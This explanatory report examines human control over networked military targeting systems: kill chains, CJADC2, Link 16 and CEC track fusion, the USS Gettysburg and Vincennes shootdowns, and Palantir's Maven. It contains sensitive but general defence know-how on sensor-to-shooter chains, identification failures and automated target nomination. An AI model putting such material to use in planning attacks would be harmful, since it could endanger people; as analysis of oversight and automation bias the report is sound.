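# Human control and supervision of networked military systems at sea, in the air and on land

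## Networked forces and what human control of them means

A networked force is a group of ships, aircraft, ground units and uncrewed vehicles that exchange data well enough for one unit's sensor to guide another unit's weapon. The sensors, links, software, people and weapons involved make up a battle network. The steps from detecting a target to attacking it and assessing the result form the sensor-to-shooter chain, or kill chain. The United States has worked on such networks for decades and now does so under the name Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). China has a counterpart called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) describes it as either China's own version of CJADC2 or a countermeasure to it.

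Human control is fairly simple when a gun crew fires at something in plain view, because the people who fire have seen the target themselves. A battle network divides the work of finding and firing at targets among people who may be hundreds of kilometres apart, and gives much of it to software. To assess human control of the network, one therefore has to ask which person controls which step, and with what information.

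### One engagement, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a drone flies along a hostile coast and its camera picks up a truck under some trees. The drone sends the image to an army headquarters on land, where software labels the truck a missile launcher and opens a track, the network's running record of one detected object. A second program compares the available weapons and proposes using a destroyer 90 kilometres offshore, whose radar cannot detect the truck. An officer at the headquarters looks at the track and the proposal on a screen and approves. The destroyer fires a missile, and while it flies, the drone keeps the truck in view and the network sends the missile updated coordinates.

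*Network Centric Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and Stein, 1999), an early book setting out the idea, divides an engagement into five steps. The table applies these steps to the invented case and adds a sixth for what happens after the launch.

| Step | What happens | Where a person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The camera picks up the truck | An operator chose the patrol area; nobody need be watching the video |
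| Identify | Software labels the truck a launcher | An analyst confirms the label, if procedure demands it |
| Decide | Software proposes the destroyer | The officer approves or refuses |
| Convey | A data link carries the order to the ship | Nobody, as long as the link works |
| Aim and fire | The ship's system loads the coordinates and launches | The crew can delay or decline |
| Follow and assess | The missile receives updates; the drone films the impact | An analyst judges the result |

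All of this has to fit into what *Network Centric Warfare* calls a time budget. If the launcher will drive off in ten minutes and the machines and links take eight, the officer has two minutes to think. Faster links and software could therefore give the officer longer, and the book mentions this as one use of them. A force can also use the saved time to fire sooner or at more targets.

In *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000), a committee of the National Research Council described a hypothetical future attack in which Marines meet a moving enemy force and call for fire. The network diverts a weapon already in flight from its original target and steers it to the new one by sending coordinates over a satellite link every few seconds. Whoever approved the launch would therefore have approved it against a different target. The committee considered this capability easy to describe but enormously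 hard to build, mainly because the whole exchange had to happen within seconds.

### From a fixed chain to a web

In a fixed chain, designers decide in advance which sensor feeds which weapon. For example, a warship's radar guides that warship's missiles. In a network, any sensor can in principle feed any weapon, an arrangement military writers call a kill web. Watling (2023), in *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, describes a web in which target data takes the fastest route available at the time, avoiding routes the enemy has closed. In his example, a helicopter picks up a report of enemy troops from a company's local radio mesh and passes it on over Link 16, the data link US and allied forces use to exchange tracks and orders.

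Militaries network their forces partly to extend the range at which they can attack. A platform working alone can attack only within the area that its weapon can reach and its own sensor can show clearly enough to fire on. *Network Centric Warfare* treats the platform's combat power at any moment as proportional to that area. Suppose a fighter's missile reaches 100 kilometres but the crew can tell friend from foe only out to 40. The usable area is then (40/100)², or 16 per cent, of what the missile could cover. The National Research Council found that rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may fire, had forced air combat to take place well short of the missiles' maximum range, because crews could not identify targets further out. If another sensor identifies the target, the crew can use most of the missile's range.

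Speed is the second attraction. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, describes operations centres where analysts read data off several displays and type it into another system, known as "swivel chair" work. Joining the data removes the typing. US Central Command told GAO that new ways of sharing and processing data had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. This figure is the command's own and does not show how many of those targets were correct.

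The third is survival of losses. If a chain has five links and each works nine times in ten, the whole chain works 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59 per cent. If each link has one independent backup, each step fails only once in a hundred, and the chain works 0.99⁵ of the time, or about 95 per cent. But the backups are not independent if jamming can block a link and its backup at once, and the figure then falls back to near 59 per cent. Harrison (2021), in *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expects opponents to attack satellites, radios and ground stations together. He wants networks that break into smaller working pieces under attack and rejoin when they can.

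Networking sensors and weapons makes human oversight harder. If five sensors and four weapons work in fixed pairs, there are at most four chains, and a staff can rehearse them all. If any sensor can serve any weapon, there are twenty possible pairs, different routes and programs might connect each pair, and nobody will have practised most of the combinations.

### From naval data links to CJADC2

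Navies were the first to network their forces because they had the most pressing reason. Before radio, a warship out of sight of its fleet was on its own, and designers built it to fight alone. *Using the War Room Process To Explore Network-Centric Warfare* (Sinex, Lilly and Harlow, 2000) traces the change to networking to fast, low-flying missiles, which left a ship too little warning if it relied on its own radar. Data links such as Link 16 let units exchange tracks by computer instead of by voice. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability went further and shared the radar returns themselves, so that a ship could fire at a missile its own radar could not detect.

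In the late 1990s Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and others turned this into a general theory, network-centric warfare. Its central claim was that scattered forces with a common picture could coordinate themselves and act faster than an enemy could respond. The theory had critics from the start. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, the Marine colonel T. X. Hammes read Cebrowski and his co-author John Garstka as promising total dominance of the battlefield, and pointed to their reliance on business studies. At the Johns Hopkins laboratory where Sinex and colleagues worked, a study team argued over whether speed would require automating parts of command, since automation might lead a force to fire on the wrong target. That dispute has never been fully settled, though Cebrowski and Garstka argued in 1998 that the lower levels of command had to be automated.

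The programmes meant to deliver the theory mostly failed. According to the CSIS brief, the technology was not ready, requirements came before the technical detail, and the Pentagon office responsible for networking had no power over the services' budgets. The Defense Department tried again in 2019 with Joint All-Domain Command and Control. In 2023 it added "Combined" to the name to signal that the United States fights alongside allies (Demarest, 2023, *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*).

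CJADC2 is a concept for guiding many purchases, not a single machine. Its first slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard this as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO also found that the department had no framework for judging whether a given project contributed to the goal, and its three recommendations were still open in early 2026. The department nevertheless wants to raise the budget line for joint command software from about $240 million in fiscal 2026 to more than $2 billion in fiscal 2027, mostly to widen access to Maven, a command application made by Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). Many systems still need to be connected. In the early summer of 2026, the US Army ran a multi-week event to link systems that had usually worked in isolation, as Danfelt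 (2026) describes in *CSC2 ‘Breaks Out’ at Historic Army Hackathon, Operation Jailbreak*.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe a person's role in an attack. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. With the human *out of the loop*, the system selects and attacks targets, and no one can approve or stop the attack.

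These terms suit a single weapon. In a network, they have to apply to each step separately, because the human's role differs between steps. In the invented case, the officer is in the loop for the decision to fire. If the software's label stands unless an analyst objects, the analyst is on the loop for identification. Everyone is out of the loop when the network picks a route for the data. A force could truthfully describe the whole arrangement as having a human in the loop, although the description would cover only the decision to fire, which is one row of the table.

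Watling expects that keeping a human in the loop will be impractical "most of the time" for the AI tools that set priorities and fuse data in his proposed network, and that staff will not be able to follow how the tools reached their results. He would keep people on the loop and judge each tool by its results in a clearly defined task. The proposal is less drastic because these tools sort information and do not themselves fire, but the approving officer sees the information as the tools have sorted it.

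Engineers use the broader term *supervisory control* for an arrangement in which a person sets goals, monitors a machine that does the moment-to-moment work, and intervenes when something goes wrong. A drone operator who draws a patrol area on a map and lets the aircraft fly itself is exercising supervisory control. Most human work in a battle network is of this kind. It requires people to notice when the machine needs help, which is difficult after long stretches in which it needed none.

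### Four senses of control

The loop terms leave out too much to serve as a test of control on their own. In ordinary use the word covers at least four things:

- **Knowing** what the system is doing, and on what grounds.
- **Being able to change it**: a working means to stop, redirect or correct it in time.
- **Having the authority** to do so under orders and law.
- **Answering** for the result afterwards.

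Research on automated vehicles and other machines uses a similar division. *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch and colleagues, 2012) describes the relationship in terms of ability, authority, control and responsibility. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) adds that these four need to be consistent with one another, and that the people involved first need an adequate mental model of the system, which is roughly what "knowing" means here. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues) connects the same ideas to meaningful human control, a contested standard in law and ethics.

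On an old-fashioned gun line, the same few people mostly had knowledge of the target, control over how the system worked, authority to fire and responsibility for the result. In the invented engagement, these are divided among different people. The drone's operator has the best view of the truck but no authority over the missile. An engineer who tuned the identification software can change what it will label a launcher next month, but may never learn that this attack took place. The officer has the authority but knows only what the screen shows. The person who answers for the strike may be a commander who was asleep when it happened.

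This can happen without any AI. *Network Centric Warfare* recounts a 1978 exercise in which Australian F-111 bombers got through the defences of a US carrier group. American F-14 crews had the bombers on their own radar, but a controller aboard ship, working from worse information, sent them towards targets that did not exist. The following year the Navy approved a remedy for the whole fleet called "Command by Negation", which let crews engage at will unless a commander ordered otherwise. This gave authority to the people with the best information, and it worked for pilots, who could be held accountable for what they did. Where software has the best information, the same reasoning leads to letting it fire, even though it cannot be held accountable.

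Having a person approve each weapon secures one of the four senses of control, authority, at one point in the process, but the choice that mattered may have come earlier. In Watling's design, staff write the force's priorities in advance into mission data files, which determine which detections the network sends to the headquarters that controls fire. If a type of launcher is missing from those files, the officer there may never see it on screen, and so never decide whether to fire on it. Watling would also let a headquarters clear certain fire missions in advance, so that a battalion's request goes straight to the guns assigned to it. A person would have authorised those shots, but perhaps days earlier and without knowing the targets.

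Human approval weakens further as the number of targets grows. A targeting team in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and its officials told GAO they believed that advanced AI tools could raise the figure to 5,000. That higher figure is a hope rather than a test result. Working around the clock, the team would have to process one target every 17 seconds to reach it, compared with one every 26 minutes at 55 a day. A larger staff could divide the work, but each member would then see less of what the force was doing.

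The officer's approval still matters, because the missile is not launched if the officer refuses. Watling also makes a fair case for sending most requests through a central headquarters, because it can compare more kinds of sensor than a unit at the front can and so should catch more false detections beyond the unit's line of sight. This works only if the headquarters has separate sources to compare and someone there has time to compare them.

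## How sensor reports are merged into one picture, and how the picture goes wrong

An officer usually cannot tell from the screen whether reports that agree came from separate sensors. An air-defence operator's screen shows a chart with symbols. Each symbol stands for a track, which software has built from echoes, radio replies and messages that the operator mostly never sees. The tracks that connected units see in common make up the shared picture. A crew firing at something beyond its own sight depends on that picture to tell where the target is and whose side it is on.

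### From an echo to a track

A radar sends out pulses and measures what comes back. Waves, birds, rain and the receiver's own noise also produce signals, so designers set a threshold and the radar discards anything weaker. With a low threshold, the radar detects small missiles earlier but also produces more false detections. Signals that pass the threshold become plots, each with a range, a bearing, a time and sometimes a height.

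Because one plot is weak evidence of a real object, tracking software usually waits until it has several that a single moving object could have produced, for example three in five sweeps, before it opens a track. It then estimates the object's speed and heading, predicts where the next plot should fall, and corrects the estimate when that plot arrives. The standard method, the Kalman filter, weights the prediction and the new plot by how uncertain each is. If no plot arrives, the software moves the track along its predicted course for a while. Operators call this coasting, and the track's symbol will be in the wrong place if the aircraft has turned in the meantime.

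### Deciding whether two reports concern one object

Suppose a cruiser and a surveillance aircraft both report a jet, and the two positions do not quite match. The software has to decide whether there is one jet or two, a step called correlation.

The calculation starts from the sensors' known errors. Suppose the cruiser's radar has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 300 metres in each horizontal direction and the aircraft's radar has one of 400 metres. If the errors are independent, the typical gap between two reports of the same jet is √(300² + 400²), or 500 metres, in each direction. The chance that the two reports lie more than a distance *d* apart is then exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where σ is 500 metres. That chance is 13.5 per cent for a distance of 1 kilometre and 1.1 per cent for 1.5 kilometres.

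Software that merges only reports less than a kilometre apart will therefore split one jet into two about once in seven comparisons. Widening the limit to 1.5 kilometres reduces that to about once in 90, but the software may then merge two jets flying 1.2 kilometres apart into one. Comparing speed and heading helps, but not with aircraft in formation, which share both.

The calculation also assumes that the sensors use the same time and the same direction for north. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers a kilometre in four seconds. If a message arrives four seconds late and its timestamp doesn't account for the delay, the jet's plotted position is wrong by a kilometre, which is the whole of the narrower limit. A one-degree error in a ship's bearing shifts the position by about the same distance at a range of 60 kilometres.

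### Numbers and identities

Once the software has matched reports to a single object, it gives the track a number so that people and machines can refer to it. Link 11, the data link that Link 16 has largely replaced, used four digits from 0 to 7, which allows 4,096 numbers. Link 16 allows about half a million. Each ship draws on its own block of numbers. If two ships have numbered the same aircraft separately and the software later correlates the tracks, one number drops out of use, and a ship may later give it to a different object.

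An operator or a program then assigns an identity, such as friend, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile. No single device supplies the identity, so the operator or program infers it from flight plans, air corridors, the aircraft's takeoff point, speed and height, any radar signals it emits, and Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). An IFF set on the ship sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. Mode 5 is the current encrypted military version, while airliners answer in an unencrypted civil mode.

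IFF can identify an aircraft as friendly but not as hostile. An aircraft that appears not to answer may be an enemy, a friend with a broken transponder, or a friend whose answer reached a ship that failed to display it. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003 after the jet gave no usable IFF reply.

The identity label belongs to the track rather than the aircraft, so if the software moves the track onto the wrong object, the label moves with it.

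### What Link 16 and Cooperative Engagement Capability share

Units on Link 16 exchange finished tracks. The rules let only one unit at a time report an aircraft, normally the unit with the best data, so that five ships don't report the same aircraft five times. Each friendly unit also broadcasts its own position and identity in a precise participant location and identification (PPLI) message. A fighter with a working terminal therefore appears as a friend on a ship's display even if neither the ship's radar nor its IFF has picked it up.

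In the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), units share the radar measurements themselves, and each unit runs the same tracking calculation on the pooled data, so all of them should arrive at the same composite track. If a headland blocks one ship's radar, measurements from other units keep the track going.

A composite track can be accurate to a few metres and still have no identity, because the software has to identify it by matching it to an IFF reply or some other clue. On a cruiser with both CEC and Link 16, the combat system has to match the tracks from each with its own radar tracks and the IFF replies. This matching can fail even when all four inputs are sound.

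### Duplicates, swaps and stale labels

A duplicate track appears when the software treats one aircraft as two. The error matters most when only one of the two symbols is labeled with the aircraft's identity. The operator then sees a returning friendly jet with an unidentified object close behind it, which is also how a missile chasing the jet would look.

Tracks can swap when two aircraft cross or fly close together. For example, track A may follow a friendly aircraft and track B an intruder. If the software assigns the next plots to the wrong tracks, each aircraft is shown with the other's track number and label. Both tracks continue smoothly on the screen, so an operator who looked away during the crossing has no reason to suspect a swap.

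Labels and positions also become outdated. If an object is moving at 250 metres per second, a position that is one minute old is wrong by up to 15 kilometres. An identity label can be outdated because an operator marked a track "unknown" during a link failure and nobody updated it after the link was restored.

### One report counted twice

Several reports that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they come from separate observations. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how large the error can be when reports of the same observation are counted as separate evidence.

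Suppose that one in ten unidentified aircraft in some area is hostile. A sensor then reports hostile behaviour, and such a report is nine times likelier if the aircraft is hostile than if it is not. In the odds form of the rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by that ratio:

(1 : 9) × 9 = 1 : 1, or 50 per cent.

Now the report returns by another route. A second ship has received it over the data link and passes it on by voice, and an officer at headquarters takes this for confirmation:

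(1 : 1) × 9 = 9 : 1, or 90 per cent.

A third arrival would make it 81 to 1, or almost 99 per cent. Nobody has observed the aircraft again since the first report.

Counting cases shows why the second multiplication is wrong. If 100 of 1,000 such aircraft are hostile, and the sensor reports 90 per cent of the hostile ones and 10 per cent of the others, it reports 90 hostile aircraft and 90 harmless ones. A second, independent sensor with the same rates would report 81 of those hostile aircraft and 9 of the harmless ones, and the officer would be right to say 90 per cent. But if the second message is a copy of the first, all 180 aircraft are "confirmed", and half of them are still harmless.

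The Link 16 rule that one unit reports each track exists partly to prevent this. The rule does not stop two people from reading the same wrong symbol on two consoles and agreeing with each other aloud, and it fails when an object has a duplicate track that a second unit then reports. Fusion software can guard against hidden copies by recording where each item came from. It can also assume that reports might be copies and give them less combined weight, but this discards real confirmation when the reports are independent.

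### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second narrowly missed. The Navy released a redacted investigation a year later, which U.S. Fleet Forces Command announced in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

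The Gettysburg was the strike group's air defence commander, responsible for sorting friendly aircraft from threats on behalf of the other ships. CAPSS (2026), an Indian institute for air-power studies, writes that the cruiser deployed with known problems in IFF, CEC and Link 16. Early in the deployment, the Navy also found that the ship's core interoperability system was significantly degraded, with problems in tracking, identification and weapons coordination, according to a Business Insider article that Ubirata Online republished.

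The ship had little practice with the group it was defending. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of tanker ships had cut a joint training voyage from ten days to two. According to Air Force Times, one strike group official told investigators that there had been no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

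Published figures for how long the two ships operated together differ because they cover different periods. Over the whole deployment, the Gettysburg spent nearly 60 per cent of its time under way apart from the carrier, and so a little over 40 per cent with it. In the last 45 days before the shootdown, it was with the group for only seven, or about 15 per cent. Air Force Times also reports that the carrier arrived in the Red Sea ten days before the incident, while other accounts say seven. But it dates the Gettysburg's arrival to 18 December, four days after the carrier's, which puts the carrier there on the 14th and supports the figure of seven days.

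By then the identification equipment was failing routinely. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer logged an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day, according to CAPSS. Sailors reported that old IFF returns stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and IFF replies did not correlate with CEC tracks, according to the investigators' list quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16 dropped out repeatedly, and on the evening of 21 December it was down for about three hours.

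That evening the strike group launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning it, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. The air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's air defence briefing, and not every unit involved had received it. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, and the group sent more of the strike jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern.

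The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, amid reports of more drones in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. A Houthi cruise missile flying towards the carrier and a Super Hornet coming in to land on it both approach the ship at high speed.

As the jets came back, several sources of information failed or weakened together. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its own helicopter could land. Its IFF was faulty, and so was the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye surveillance aircraft overhead. The watch was changing over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the incoming team did not know about the IFF malfunction. Some radio calls went unacknowledged, and people aboard believed all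 friendly aircraft had landed. The displays showed the jets as "unknown", and the team took them for cruise missiles.

The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Zulu (Greenwich) time on 21 December. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) calls this local time, but that cannot be right because the Navy dates the incident to the 22nd. In Yemen, three hours ahead of Greenwich, it was 2:25 a.m. on the 22nd. TWZ puts the shot shortly before 2 a.m. local time, which would fit if the ships kept their clocks two hours ahead of Greenwich, at 1:25.

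The first jet was working as a tanker and had just refuelled the second. Its crew saw the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. The second crew, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another launch. They lit their afterburners and stayed in the aircraft, and the missile passed one to two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

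On the strike group's staff, a legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who ran the staff's watch, gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The second missile left within about a minute of the first, so only a very quick order could have stopped it. For the remaining four minutes, the third aircraft and any others still in the air were exposed to a ship whose crew had not yet understood its mistake.

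### The captain and the equipment

Investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They found that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. He had low awareness of the situation, they found, and his team could not help him regain it. The ship got a new captain in January 2025. The Washington Times describes the change as the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report does not say whether the Navy removed Hodges for cause.

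The evidence for this finding includes "multiple data points" that should have shown the crew the jets were friendly, and the jets' position in the area where aircraft returning to the carrier would be. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators concluded people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. But the published accounts do not set out most of the data points, and the Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released together, so outsiders cannot check how many of those clues were on the captain's screen in the minute before he fired.

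The case for blaming the equipment is stronger than the Navy's announcement suggests. The announcement cites poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up when something looks wrong) and a lack of cohesion, but does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist repeats that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article describes malfunctions in the cruiser's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar. At the press briefing, a Navy surface warfare officer said the IFF interoperability problem affected ships across the fleet. Another officer said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that the Gettysburg and many other US warships use.

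A hypothetical calculation shows how much the faults could have mattered. Suppose again that an unidentified contact has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, and that an enemy missile never answers an IFF query. If the ship's IFF shows the replies of 95 per cent of friends, silence is twenty times as likely from a missile as from a friend, and the probability that a silent contact is hostile rises to 69 per cent. If a faulty IFF misses the replies of half of all friends, silence is only twice as likely from a missile, and the probability rises to 18 per cent. If the IFF shows no replies at all, silence is equally likely from either, and the probability stays at 10 per cent.

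| State of the IFF | Friends whose reply appears | Chance of a threat after no reply |
|---|---|---|
| Working well | 95% | 69% |
| Failing often | 50% | 18% |
| Showing nothing | 0% | 10% |

A crew that assumes the top row applies when its equipment is performing as in the middle row overestimates the threat almost fourfold, even if it reasons correctly. If it also treats a missing Link 16 position message as a second sign, and trusts that system just as much, its estimate rises to 98 per cent. If each system independently missed half of all friends, the correct figure would be 31 per cent. Investigators found that the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working contributed to the error. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* likewise reports that people throughout the chain of command relied too heavily on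 what the ship's technology showed. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

Investigators knew about the faults but still blamed the captain, because they thought he could have understood them and worked around them. That is a reasonable standard for a captain when the log shows eleven failures a day. It is harsher for the operators who had just taken over their consoles, since nobody had told them that the IFF was down. Information about the failures had not gone properly up the chain of command either. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group.

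Working IFF and Link 16 would probably have prevented the shootdown, because the jets would have appeared as friends. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the faults meant the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and might misidentify them, though he too called the order to fire inappropriate. The equipment faults do not explain why people still gave no order when a warning came by voice after the first missile. The fair verdict is that bad inputs created the false threat, and that the captain and the staff above him did not use the means they had to catch it.

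With the cruiser's radar coverage reduced, the Hawkeye's radar faulty and IFF replies missing, a working CEC would have had little data to pool and might not have saved the jet that night. Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* therefore goes too far in claiming that a working CEC would have removed any chance of the mistake. The post also says that CEC was down. The log and the sailors' accounts support the view that CEC and IFF were not matching up.

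### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, an earlier ship with the same Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The crew identified it as an Iranian F-14, and operators reported that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's data recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing steadily and answering IFF in the civil mode.

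The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the error lay in how people read and passed on its data. It also found that the idea of an F-14 probably arose because an operator left his IFF query aimed at the airport after the airliner had moved off, and credited the airliner with a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Software makes the same type of correlation error.

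The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. Fogarty's report attributes them to stress and to "scenario fulfillment," in which people who expect an attack fit what they see to that expectation. Intelligence had warned of possible Iranian action around the holiday weekend, the ship was already under fire, and someone had called the aircraft an F-14 early on. Once operators believed that, they took its approach as an attack.

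Later analysts, including Kristen Dotterway and Karlene Roberts, pointed to a change in the airliner's track number. The Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474, while a nearby ship, USS Sides, had numbered it 4131. When the data link merged the two tracks, it kept 4131. On the analysts' account, another ship's system then gave 4474 to a distant US Navy aircraft that happened to be descending. When the captain asked what 4474 was doing, someone could have entered that number and read out the Navy aircraft's height instead of the airliner's.

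Whether the old track number misled anyone is more disputed than whether two ships numbered the airliner separately. Confusion over the number would explain why the reports gave specific figures for a descent. If expectation alone were the cause, operators would have had to misread or imagine those figures. But the number explanation depends on somebody looking up the old number at the critical moment, and it does not explain why others who had the right track in front of them failed to correct the report. Both explanations could be true, since a wrong number could have supplied the false heights and expectation could have kept people from questioning them.

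The Navy judged the two captains very differently. Fogarty's investigation accepted that the captain of the Vincennes had acted reasonably on what his crew told him, even though his ship's system held the correct data. The captain of the Gettysburg took most of the blame, although his ship's systems were leaving out the data that would have shown him his mistake.

### What an operator would need to see

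The Vincennes consoles showed the airliner's altitude as a number but did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To work that out, an operator had to remember the last figure and compare it with the new one during a gun battle. The official investigation led to recommendations for better altitude displays. The Gettysburg's crew needed more basic information, namely whether a blank on the screen meant that an aircraft had not answered or that the ship could not show an answer.

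An operator needs to know where each input to a track came from, how old it is and whether the equipment supplying it is working. The table shows an invented example of a single "unknown" track approaching a carrier at night.

| Input | What a plain display shows | What the operator would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | No reply | The set has failed three times this watch and has shown no friend's reply for ten minutes |
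| Link 16 | No friendly unit at this position | The link dropped four minutes ago; a friendly jet was then on course for this spot |
| Ship's radar | A fast object closing | Part of the coverage was off until a minute ago, so the track has no earlier history |
| Second ship | "Hostile" | The second ship is repeating this ship's own report |

In the middle column alone, four inputs seem to agree on a threat. The right-hand column shows that only one is a real observation, that of a fast object closing, and that there is good reason to call the jet by radio before firing.

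Showing all of this for every track would overwhelm the operator, since a strike group's picture may hold hundreds of tracks. Designers could instead keep the details one click away and show a warning only when an operator is about to treat a track as hostile based on a failing input. A general fault light would help less, because on the Gettysburg it would have come on about eleven times a day, and crews soon learn to ignore a light that comes on that often.

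Equipment also cannot always detect its own faults. An IFF set may pass its internal test and still fail to match replies to tracks. Crews can check for this using a friendly unit whose position they already know. If the ship's own helicopter is on final approach with its transponder on and the display shows no reply, the fault is more likely on the ship than in the helicopter. The crew then has to tell the next watch what the check showed.

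## How software turns the picture into targets

A track becomes a target when someone proposes to attack the object it records. Hew (2017) distinguishes tracks from actions in *New Paths from Sensor to Shooter*, a study for Australia's defence science agency. In his model, a track only describes an object, while an action specifies which unit will do something to that object, with which weapon and when. An activity he calls "decide" takes in tracks and produces actions. Hew leaves open whether a person or a machine carries out this activity.

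US forces now do much of this work in Maven, a name used for both a Pentagon programme and a Palantir application. The programme, Project Maven, trained algorithms to detect people and vehicles in drone video, a technique called computer vision. In the application, the Maven Smart System, staff see those detections alongside other intelligence and act on them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, recounts that Google was the programme's first technology partner, and that Palantir replaced it after it left in 2018 following protests. The distinction matters when somebody blames "Maven" for a strike, because the algorithm may have mistaken a bus for a launcher, or the application may have displayed a record that somebody else got wrong.

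The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Many of them probably never handle a target, since the Pentagon is extending the system to all its commands and to the National Guard Bureau. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the department to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, a status that gives a system a settled place in the budget and makes it much harder to drop than a trial. The Pentagon also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to its own Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The head of that office says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven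 is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

### One target, step by step

If the staff in the invented case of the truck under the trees used an application like Maven, the work would divide roughly as follows.

| Step | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Data in | Collects video, tracks, reports and database records | Which sources to connect, and who keeps them current |
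| Detection | Marks the truck and labels it a probable launcher | How confident a label must be before it appears |
| Nomination | Adds the truck to a list of proposed targets | Whether attacking it serves the operation |
| Checking | Puts imagery and earlier reports side by side | Whether the label is right, and who else is nearby |
| Matching | Ranks the weapons that could reach it | Which ranking rule to use, and whether to take the top result |
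| Approval | Presents target and weapon together | Whether to attack |
| Tasking | Sends the order and coordinates to the destroyer | Whether the crew fires |
| Assessment | Compares imagery from before and after | What the weapon hit, and which records need correcting |

Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs and is used between the first intelligence reports and the later stages of review, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally each handled a target in turn. They still take part, but most now start from what Maven shows them.

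The first generation of detection algorithms was less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). An accuracy figure alone can mean that an algorithm missed most vehicles or that most of its detections were false. Analysts still have to search for whatever an algorithm misses, and false detections add to their work because they have to weed them out.

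A correct detection can still lead to a bad attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi writes that Maven's algorithm picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. A labourer named Barakat, whose friends were driving him home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On Barakat's account, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, but that kind of detection cannot show who is inside, which the commander had to judge in the middle of a raid.

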